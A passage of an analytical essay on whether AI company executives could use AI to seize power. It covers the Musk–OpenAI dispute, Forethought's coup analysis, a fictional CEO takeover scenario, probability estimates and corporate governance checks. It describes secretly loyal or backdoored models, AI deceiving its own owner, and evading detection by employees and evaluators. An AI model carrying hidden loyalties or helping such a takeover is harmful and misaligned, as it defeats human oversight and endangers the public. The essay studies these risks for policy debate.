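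The notes show people maneuvering for control of a promising company and feeling guilty about it. Brockman wrote that they had a "great position of power" that could vanish quickly, but he was describing their position in the dispute with Musk. He did not discuss power over anyone outside the company.

In the same post, OpenAI claims that when the founders asked Musk about succession, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. If he meant it, he was thinking of AGI as something a family could inherit, and the remark would be the most alarming in the dispute. But OpenAI published this claim more than eight years after the conversation, during a lawsuit, and included no notes of it, so it is better to treat the remark as an unproven allegation.

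The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk's side argued that Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes", according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

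Altman and Brockman won because Musk sued too late, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether they had betrayed OpenAI's mission. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* makes the same point in its title. A verdict on those claims would still not have settled whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to become a dictator, because Musk was suing over a charity's purpose and money.

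### The reported idea of a bidding war

A few weeks before the verdict, the New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses how Altman has presented OpenAI to investors, regulators and world leaders. His candor matters here because so many of the company's promises leave the decision to its own management. But a chief executive can mislead his board to keep his job or close a deal without wanting to overpower anyone.

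The allegation closest to destructive use of AI concerns Brockman. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, citing the New Yorker, says that Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could instead profit from the rivalry between governments, even those of China and Russia, and might get them to bid against each other. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it.

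Brockman's emails contain a little evidence for each side. In July 2017, he sent Musk a plan in which OpenAI would begin as a nonprofit, become a for-profit and end as a "Government project", with question marks for the date. So he was already thinking about selling to or joining a government. But in January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should be unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", which is hard to reconcile with encouraging such a race for money. He was trying to keep Musk's support at the time, so he had reason to sound responsible.

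A conversation like this probably took place, since more than one former employee describes it, but people say reckless things in meetings and OpenAI never held an auction. If Brockman was serious, he was willing to sell a decisive advantage to whichever state bid the most. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the technology from autocracies and would accept almost any sacrifice to do so.

### How much the founders' suspicions prove

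The founders wrote most of these emails for one another, years before anyone sued. That makes them better evidence than a public essay, but the lawyers and publicists who released them were trying to win a case. OpenAI published the exchanges in which Musk demands control, while Musk's side published the passages in which Brockman expresses guilt. The court's and OpenAI's versions of "Honest Thoughts" differ in a few words and in the time of Altman's reply, but the passages about control match, so there is little reason to suspect forgery. Omission is a bigger problem. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email, and people planning something worse would have been at least as careful about what they put in writing.

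Sending "Honest Thoughts" also risked losing Musk, OpenAI's main donor. According to notes Brockman made that November, Musk said he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had kept quiet for fear of losing him, and they did lose his money. They must have believed what they wrote to take that risk. Musk, in contrast, lost nothing by accusing Hassabis, and the accusation helped him recruit researchers and justify high salaries.

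Even a sincere suspicion may be wrong, and Musk demanded control of a company he was funding. To use invented percentages again, perhaps 95% of people who would abuse AGI to rule others would make that demand, and so would 50% of entrepreneurs who only want to run their own business. The demand would then be 1.9 times as likely from the first group, so it should almost double a small initial suspicion of Musk. His later conduct in Ukraine is stronger evidence that he will act alone when the stakes are high, though there he mostly withheld a service.

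The emails are more useful as evidence about company structure. Musk and Altman were rivals for the top job in 2017. They, Sutskever and Brockman knew one another well, but none of the four was willing to rely on another's good intentions. Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk control of OpenAI, but he now has much the same kind of control over SpaceX, which owns xAI.

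## Estimates that a company head would use AI to seize power

In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk could become a dictator by controlling OpenAI, but they didn't explain how the head of a company could come to rule a country. Several researchers have since tried to explain it, and a few have estimated how likely a takeover is. One team's guesses for a takeover by a company head range from 2% to 20%.

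### Why rulers need helpers

The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a small research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper starts, as Amodei does, from the fact that a ruler depends on helpers, who can refuse orders, leak his plans or support somebody else.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them support whoever seems to be winning. Plotters with perhaps a tenth of an army can therefore succeed if the rest believe the coup is certain to succeed. In an established democracy, plotters rarely get that far, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

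AI could do the helpers' work without having to agree with the ruler. Forethought is considering systems far more capable than today's, which would be better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. If such systems were as efficient as the human brain, Forethought thinks AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. It acknowledges wide disagreement about whether and when AI will become that capable. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, that a company head who secretly diverted 1% of his computing power might have the equivalent of a million capable people working out how to seize power for him.

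### What a company head has and a president lacks

The authors name three risk factors, and a company head does not benefit equally from all of them.

Leaders could get AI workers loyal to them alone. This mostly helps heads of state. A president who commands the armed forces can openly ask for military robots that obey him, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow it. A company head doesn't command an army, but he can have obedient AI workers inside his own company. Forethought imagines a developer that trains an AI engineer to follow every legal instruction. Some staff want it to have ethical limits too, but management replies that these would slow the work down. The AI engineer would later help with something harmful that no law yet forbids.

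A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system does its ordinary work well while waiting for a chance to help them. Company heads are best placed to create a secret loyalty because they control how the company trains its models, whereas a president would need accomplices at the developer. If AI systems build their own successors, one with a secret loyalty could pass it on, and the successors might end up in government offices and weapons.

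Researchers have produced something like a secret loyalty on a small scale. In an Anthropic experiment that Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson considers such tricks crude and thinks anyone who could try a million different inputs on a model like this would probably notice. But he expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can hide aims of their own, because someone would be deliberately working to install them. He is probably right about the order, though deliberate work also leaves records and witnesses.

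The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A company head has this from the start, because developers use their models for months before releasing them. A president would have to take it from the companies. Forethought expects fewer people to have access over time. A company has good reason to keep a model with dangerous skills from the public and most of its employees, but the chief executive can demand access anyway.

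Exclusive access and secret loyalties are thus mainly advantages for a company head, while open loyalty is mainly an advantage for a president. Open loyalty may be worth more. In the AXRP interview, Davidson pointed out that a company head would have to keep the model's loyalty secret for years, and that someone might discover it by running better tests on an old copy of the model. A president could do everything in public and give a legal reason for each step.

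### A story about a takeover

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* turns these ideas into a story. It uses the same timetable and fictional company, OpenBrain, as the group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast.

OpenBrain's head founded the company hoping to cure cancer and fix the climate, but he also likes being in charge. By the summer of 2027, he has come to expect that the government will take over or cripple his company once it understands what AI can do. He secretly has the company's AI made loyal to himself before deciding whether or how he will use it, and before the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain. The government then merges the rival American projects into his, and the economy and the armed forces come to depend on the AI. The AI also improves his public image and quietly hinders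 his rivals.

An ally of the company head wins the presidency in 2028 and appoints him as an adviser. Without an armed coup, he gradually becomes the real ruler while the president keeps the title. The writers compare him to a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan in the emperor's name.

The story depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI the goals they want it to have.
- Checking what goals an AI has is harder, so nobody discovers the plot in time.
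- One company, in one country, has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

The AI Futures Project thinks that developers may well fail to give AI the right goals. It also admits that its first two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can check an AI's goals, its developers can't easily know that they gave it the right ones. It leaves readers to decide how dubious its assumption about the executive is.

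That last assumption may be easier to meet than it seems. The man in the story starts out fearing that officials will misuse AI and wanting to keep his options open, not planning to become a dictator. He grows more ambitious as his power grows. Yarhi-Milo would call a state that behaved this way opportunistic. Forethought also suspects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. So an estimate of motive should include people who would secretly keep such a chance for themselves, as well as those who already want to rule.

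### What 2% to 20% means

The AI Futures Project team's guesses at the chance that a company head will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The overall chance is this figure multiplied by the probability that AI does not take over.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 25% chance of taking over. Then there is a 75% chance that it doesn't, and the overall range is

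0.75 × 2% = 1.5%  
0.75 × 20% = 15%

This assumes that no company head could be dictator if AI had taken over the world. Davidson puts the chance of an AI takeover closer to 10%, which would give 1.8% to 18%. The condition therefore affects the estimate much less than the disagreement within the team, whose highest guess is ten times its lowest. The team adds that the probability would be higher if small groups were counted as well as single executives.

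A range this wide is easier to examine in steps. Here is one possible set of chances, all invented, with each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| One company gains a commanding lead | 50% |
| Its developers can make the AI do what they intend | 50% |
| The head of that company would seize power if he could | 10% |
| He escapes detection until it is too late to stop him | 50% |

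Multiplying them gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1.25%, which is 1 chance in 80. If the chance of a motive is 50% instead of 10%, the result is 6.25%, or 1 in 16. Two people who agree about all the technical questions can therefore differ by a factor of five because they judge one man's character differently.

If developers can control their AI, which is roughly the condition the team attached, the same numbers give a chance of 2.5% with the lower figure for motive and 12.5% with the higher one. Both are within the team's range. To reach 20%, the top of the range, the chance of a motive would have to be 80% if the other numbers stayed the same. So anyone who gives an estimate that high must believe either that most company heads would seize power if they could, or that a commanding lead and successful concealment are much more likely than not.

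Multiplying steps like this can also mislead. The person who most wants power may push hardest for the lead, which would make the head of the leading company more likely than an average executive to have the motive. Success may tempt someone who had no such wish before. Both possibilities raise the estimate, but the calculation leaves out whether an undetected plan would work, and including that step would lower it.

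Fear, as well as ambition, could lead a company head to try to seize power, just as it could lead to sabotage. Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration* that people who expect others to seize power may try to do it first. Widely publicized estimates of the danger could make that fear worse.

### What other estimates measured

When AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson answered 10% and called the number "very made up". His estimate covers coups by presidents as well as company heads, and he didn't say how much of it applied to each.

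Filan asked Davidson to explain his 10% figure. Davidson thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop the strongest AI and that their heads would use it to gain some extra influence. He saw an early sign of this in Musk, whom he accused of altering the instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk likes. He was less sure that an executive would go as far as making an AI secretly loyal to him, or that the plan would then succeed, and he suggested 40% for each of two such steps. Those multiply to 16%, which is higher than his estimate. He also wondered whether the estimate should be higher because a coup could come from either a company or a government, so it is best read as "unlikely, but far from negligible".

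Surveys of larger groups have measured other things:

| Who estimated | Figure | What it measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project team | 2% to 20% | A company head uses AI to become dictator | AI itself does not take over |
| Davidson | About 10% | An AI-enabled coup in the United States, by anyone | None |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | About 25% | Two more large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 | AI progress is rapid |
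| Experts, Saeri and colleagues | Above 10% | Catastrophic harm from the centralization of power | Society takes pragmatic measures against it |

The 25% figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public conducted in May and June. Respondents forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be classed as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. China and Russia are now, and without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 25% chance of four or more. Respondents who gave high numbers mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression, which are things governments do. The index would count a country where an elected leader slowly dismantled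 the courts or a general seized power, but might not count one where a company head ruled through the president.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds of risk. The centralization of power was one of a handful for which the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% even with pragmatic measures against it, though all 24 were above 5%. The category covers power gained by anyone, so the estimate can't be turned into a probability that a company head would use AI to seize power.

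Polls of the public address the question even less directly. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults, and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Some might have answered that way because of lost jobs or chatbots that invent facts. This distrust is hardly evidence that any company head wants to seize power, though it might make voters support stricter laws.

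The estimates are also less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project says it drew heavily on Forethought's work, and each group thanks members of the other for comments. People who choose to study coups probably consider them more likely than their colleagues do. Their estimates could still be right, but the fact that they agree justifies only a little more confidence than one careful estimate would.

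The estimates for coups may all leave out a slower concentration of power. Hadshar said in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, because checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. For example, a government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care about its voters. Elections would continue, so a company head's takeover would have no clear date.

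### Competitors and the state

A company head would find it much harder to take over a country if his competitors had AI about as good as his. The AI Futures Project accepts this, which is why its story gives OpenBrain a large lead. Forethought thinks the risk would be smaller but still serious if several companies had equally good AI.

Davidson and his co-authors mainly reply that companies may not stay equal. Training costs keep rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. The first to automate AI research could pull far ahead within months, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Davidson compares the possible result to the market for the most advanced computer chips, which only the Taiwanese company TSMC can make. But the record they cite supports both sides. By April 2025 only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever led a well-known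 test of difficult science questions, but the lead had changed hands among them.

Hadshar concedes that automated research may speed up progress only slightly, in which case nobody would get far ahead. Davidson also thinks that having two independent developers would provide much of the protection. Each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI shut down a robot that the other's AI controls. Forecasts about executives therefore depend largely on how close the race will be. If the chance of a commanding lead in the example above were 10% instead of 50%, the result would drop from 1.25% to 0.25%.

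The state also has the army, and the American government's treatment of Anthropic shows that it is willing to act against AI companies. Forethought replies that a company head wouldn't have to defeat the army if the army's own machines were secretly loyal to him, or if a small force acted while everyone else hesitated. Competition with other countries might also push generals to install such machines before testing them properly.

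Davidson is less confident than this reply suggests. He told AXRP that hundreds of specialized systems would probably control weapons, rather than a company's general-purpose model, and that the contractors and officers who check those systems already worry about Chinese sabotage. He thinks it may be impossible for one person to keep hidden control of anything so complicated. As long as people operate most weapons, the state's armed force is a good reason to think an armed takeover by a company head is very unlikely. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover by a president, who already commands that force.

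Hadshar notes that closer government supervision would make it harder for a company head to seize power, but could make it easier for officials to do so.

### Employees who talk and AI that disobeys

Davidson agrees that employees would expose a plot today. Hundreds of people help to develop a leading model, and if a company asked them all to keep quiet about a coup, someone would soon tell the press. But he argues that AI will replace many of those people. Once AI systems do the research, one person could direct the work without any human witnesses.

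How long employees remain a safeguard therefore depends on how fast AI research is automated and whether companies keep people in charge of separate parts of it. Employees are a strong safeguard now, given how much power OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. A company head who wanted no witnesses would have to wait until AI did nearly all the work, and by then the government would probably be watching more closely. The executive in the story has only a few weeks between AI taking over the work and the government watching more closely, so his success looks lucky.

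An AI that deceives everyone else on its owner's behalf might also be deceiving its owner. Filan suggested to Davidson that there is hope in this, because the risk might deter company heads from using AI to seize power. A company head who was 95% sure that his secretly loyal AI was really loyal to him would still be taking a 5% risk of handing the country to the AI, even though people in his position already live very well.

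Davidson was not convinced, arguing that the company head might have much better tests than outsiders do, and that an AI can learn to pass other people's tests without being able to pass his. He added that the company might have released the same model despite its risks even without a plot, so the plot would add little danger. Filan answered that a plotter would want to spread his AI further and faster than an honest executive would, and Davidson accepted that this should make a worried executive hesitate.

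The AI Futures Project likewise hopes for some deterrence. From the outside, an AI that serves an executive looks just like one that is using him and will turn on him later, so he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. OpenAI's experience with the agents that attacked Hugging Face should reduce anyone's confidence. But the danger only deters people who take it seriously. The public would not be safe even if the executive were wrong about his AI, because, as Forethought points out, a coup with disobedient AI might succeed at first, until the AI removed the person who started it.

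### The missing base rate

Forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, or over three a year, though Forethought acknowledges that they have been rare in established democracies. Soldiers and politicians carried them out, not the heads of technology companies. The nearest precedent may be the East India Company, which conquered much of India from the 1750s on. It had a royal charter and, like a king, depended on many helpers, including an army that eventually exceeded 200,000 men.

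The authors reply that coups have been rare in democracies because soldiers would not take part, and that AI could remove this obstacle. Davidson also pointed out to 80,000 Hours that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power, and that Hungary had looked robust. These examples show that an elected leader can take apart a democracy from the inside, so they support his concern about presidents much better than his concern about executives, who would start without public office.

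The past can't rule out something that only future technology would make possible. For the same reason, forecasters can't check their estimates against past events, as they usually would. History gives no reason to prefer 10% to 1%, so anyone who does is relying on a view of how fast AI will improve and what the people in charge of it are like.

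## Rules meant to restrain a company's own leaders

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei ranks the groups he most fears will use powerful AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI industries second, undemocratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies fourth. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one.

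AI companies train the strongest models and know best how to use them, and some reach hundreds of millions of people. Amodei is reassured mainly by their lack of a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, which means that much of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is enough for companies this powerful.

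### Amodei's proposed promises

He suggested that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their AI products as propaganda for themselves. If Forethought's account of a takeover is right, the promise about computing power would be the most useful, because a plotter would need many AI workers that nobody else was watching.

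No frontier developer, including Anthropic, seems to have made these promises, though a few existing practices come close. OpenAI promises in its Charter not to concentrate power unduly, but the wording is too vague to stop anyone from diverting computing power. xAI has published the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, since May 2025, when someone changed them without permission and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outsiders can check these instructions for crude propaganda, but they can't check what xAI has trained into the model.

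The other companies' silence doesn't mean much, since Amodei wrote only that there "may" be value in such promises and nobody seems to have drafted a text for them to sign. His own silence means slightly more. Anthropic would lose nothing by promising not to stockpile weapons if it has no plans to, and it could limit its executives' use of computing power with some inconvenience. He apparently doesn't consider either step urgent.

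### Rules for the models

Anthropic has gone further in the rules it gives its models. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the model should think and behave. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with a coup, so it wants Claude to refuse too, even if the request comes from Anthropic. One of the constitution's few absolute rules is that Claude must never help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy for itself by considering whether someone is gaining power by a process that people widely accept as fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

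Claude may do little more than refuse, however. If it has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is bypassing official procedures, it should stop helping, but it should not deceive its developers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. For now, Anthropic also wants it to avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. These limits are reasonable, because a model that fought its developers whenever it distrusted them would be dangerous if its judgment were wrong. But a chief executive who controlled training could replace a Claude that refused with one that obeyed.

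OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI commits never to let its models facilitate mass surveillance, persecution or war crimes, and not to allow their use for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. These rules would prohibit much of what a dictator would need AI to do. But the Model Spec has no equally explicit instruction for models to refuse OpenAI itself, so it relies more on the company's leaders to keep their word.

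OpenAI applies its commitments to all deployments of its models, while Anthropic limits its constitution to its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic told Time magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the constitution. The contract limits that Anthropic defended in its dispute with the Pentagon therefore mattered more for military use than the constitution did.

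The rules are weakest inside the companies. Developers routinely make test versions of their models that refuse almost nothing. An executive who wanted help with a crime might not need to train a secretly loyal AI, because he could ask for access to one of these versions. The best protection would be a record of everyone who uses them, kept by people he can't fire.

Both companies test whether their models follow the rules. Anthropic, for example, has one AI system play a user with bad intentions and another grade Claude's replies. Such tests can show that a released model usually refuses to help plan a coup. But each company runs its own tests and chooses which model to test, so the results are poor evidence about a version that an executive wants to hide.

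### Who can remove whom

Claude can refuse an order, but the power to dismiss the person who gives it belongs to Anthropic's board of directors. According to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four directors and can remove them, while the founders' special share decides who gets the other three seats. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public shareholders can't outvote the Trust or the founders. The Trust has no direct power to dismiss CEO Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so the trustees would have to find four directors willing to do it.

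The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board is fragile. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up most of the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether the Trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda". According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties. A vote to dismiss him could have ended 3–3 and left the decision to him, unless conflict-of-interest rules excluded him.

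The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, and the agreement that governs them isn't public. They have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A governance body may be better suited to restraining a power-hungry executive. It would also help if the trustees weren't close to him, and two of them may be too close to Amodei, who thanks Shah and Fontaine for their comments on drafts of his June essay. Such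 help is normal among people who work together, but it might make them slow to suspect him.

The founders can also resist the Trust by dissolving it, which takes all seven of them and enough other votes. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees hold special voting shares, largely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Any one founder can therefore protect the Trust by refusing to join the others. This is a real safeguard against Dario Amodei acting alone, but a weak one if all seven founders, who are old colleagues, agree.

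It may also weaken with time. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share lasts until their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If only three founders were left and both Amodei siblings were among them, the siblings would be a majority and could decide how to use the share. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares.

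KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the share lapses, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Until then, the Trust's power exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement of an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The safety and risk committee is more independent. The Trust chose both of its members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. An employee who suspected a founder could at least take the matter to this committee, which has no founders on it.

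| Company | Who chooses the directors who can dismiss the chief executive | Main obstacle to dismissing him |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses four, the founders' share decides three | The founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and win enough other votes |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit, whose directors choose their own successors | Many directors can sit on both boards, and staff brought Altman back in 2023 |
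| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half the votes | None, if the two founders agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Zuckerberg himself |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Musk himself |

Sundar Pichai is probably the easiest of the five to remove, because he controls neither the votes nor the board. Altman has no controlling stake either, but he sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business when OpenAI restructured in 2025. One critic, who said Altman seems "quite effective at getting what he wants", told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement before a stock market listing.

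Nobody outside their companies can remove Zuckerberg or Musk by ordinary corporate means. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it among seven people. Anthropic's arrangement meets Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 demand that no one person should have absolute control, but it would not stop the seven as a group.

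### Evaluators, the White House accord and state laws

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Zvi, Anthropic confirms in its prospectus that it will have embedded evaluators.

Amodei was thinking mostly of accidents. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his hope that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue their developers' intended aims, could greatly reduce the risk "that something goes seriously wrong". An evaluator who examines only the model would not notice an executive misusing a perfectly obedient one. To detect this, the evaluator would need to see who uses the strongest models, how much computing power each person uses and for what purpose,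 and would need to report to someone other than the chief executive. METR's investigators saw a great deal at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but none of their questions concerned the executives.

On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though an auditor could discover misuse by a leader if allowed to look for it. The board committee would do little to restrain the leader of Meta or SpaceX, because the man it might have to investigate chooses the board's members. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. That official might restrain a company head acting against the government, but would be badly placed to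 stop one who was helping the president.

State laws are binding but narrow. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks or violent crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If an executive closely directed such an attack, it would seem to fall outside the last category because a human oversaw it. The attack would still be a crime under other laws, but this law's reporting duties might not apply.

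The whistleblower rules are more useful. California protects employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Officers and directors receive regular summaries of these reports, but an officer accused of wrongdoing is not entitled to summaries of the reports about him. This exception shows that lawmakers considered that a company's leaders might be the problem. Other employees are covered by California's general protection for people who report crimes to the authorities.

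Like the other measures, Amodei's proposal for federal regulation does not cover a seizure of power by a company head. He wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block a model's release, but he would limit both to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. He addresses seizures of power by company heads elsewhere in the essay, where he compares AI companies to the East India Company and calls for more separation of powers inside them. The only existing structure he names there is his own company's Trust.

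### Employees

Most of these checks depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and saying so, but employees have sometimes done much more. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking CEO Sundar Pichai to pull the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman, then reinstated him after most of the staff threatened to quit.

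Employees have been less successful since then. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2026, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic, but both companies accepted classified work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. On March 2, OpenAI added a clause against surveillance with purchased data. Employees may have had some influence on that change, though the company was also under heavy criticism from outside.

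The protests of 2026 failed partly because the work they opposed was legal and other suppliers were ready to do it. A secret plan to attack a competitor or take over a government would be a crime, and many employees who tolerate a defense contract would report it. A single well-placed witness with documents might be enough to stop it.

How many people know is therefore very important. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others (an invented figure, and probably too low for a coup). If n people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is

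1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 92% for 50 people but only 23% for five. Automation weakens this check, as Davidson warned, by reducing n. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. A company may go on hiring while this happens, as Anthropic has, with about 5,300 employees by September, but only the people who can see a given project count toward n.

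Automation also weakens employees' threat to resign. In 2023 OpenAI would have been worth little without its researchers, but a company whose AI did most of the research could lose many of them and continue. Employees would then have to rely on exposing wrongdoing instead of stopping work. That would make legal protection for whistleblowers more valuable, as well as rules requiring several people to approve any large use of computing power.

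### Commitments that companies have loosened

A rule doesn't restrain leaders if they can change it when it becomes inconvenient, and critics say the leaders of AI companies have done so. Google's weapons pledge is one example. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its main safety framework to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In the same revision, it removed mass persuasion, which Amodei considers the most practical danger for an AI company to exploit, from the dangers it tracks and tests for. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and the Model Spec instead.

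Critics are especially disappointed in Anthropic because it promised more. Some early supporters had understood that it would not release models ahead of its competitors'. That understanding fits its decision to hold back the first Claude. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than rival models on most common tests. In February 2026 it dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model.

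Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei gives another reason for changing voluntary rules. He says fixed requirements written in advance can take up 95% of the compliance effort while mattering very little, and can omit some of the biggest risks. This is a good reason to rewrite a list of tests, but it does not explain dropping the promise to pause, which was about what to do once a serious danger had been found. The argument from competition does explain that, but nearly any company could point to its rivals in the same way to excuse itself from nearly any burdensome promise.

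Leaders who believe that argument should want laws that bind everyone. Amodei has only partly supported such laws. Anthropic backed the three state laws and proposes a stricter federal one. But in 2024 it asked for changes to California's bill SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on all large developers. The changes weakened the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Amodei says he had mixed feelings because nobody yet knew which rules would matter. His critics say Anthropic lobbied against the kind of law that would have let a company pause without falling behind its rivals.

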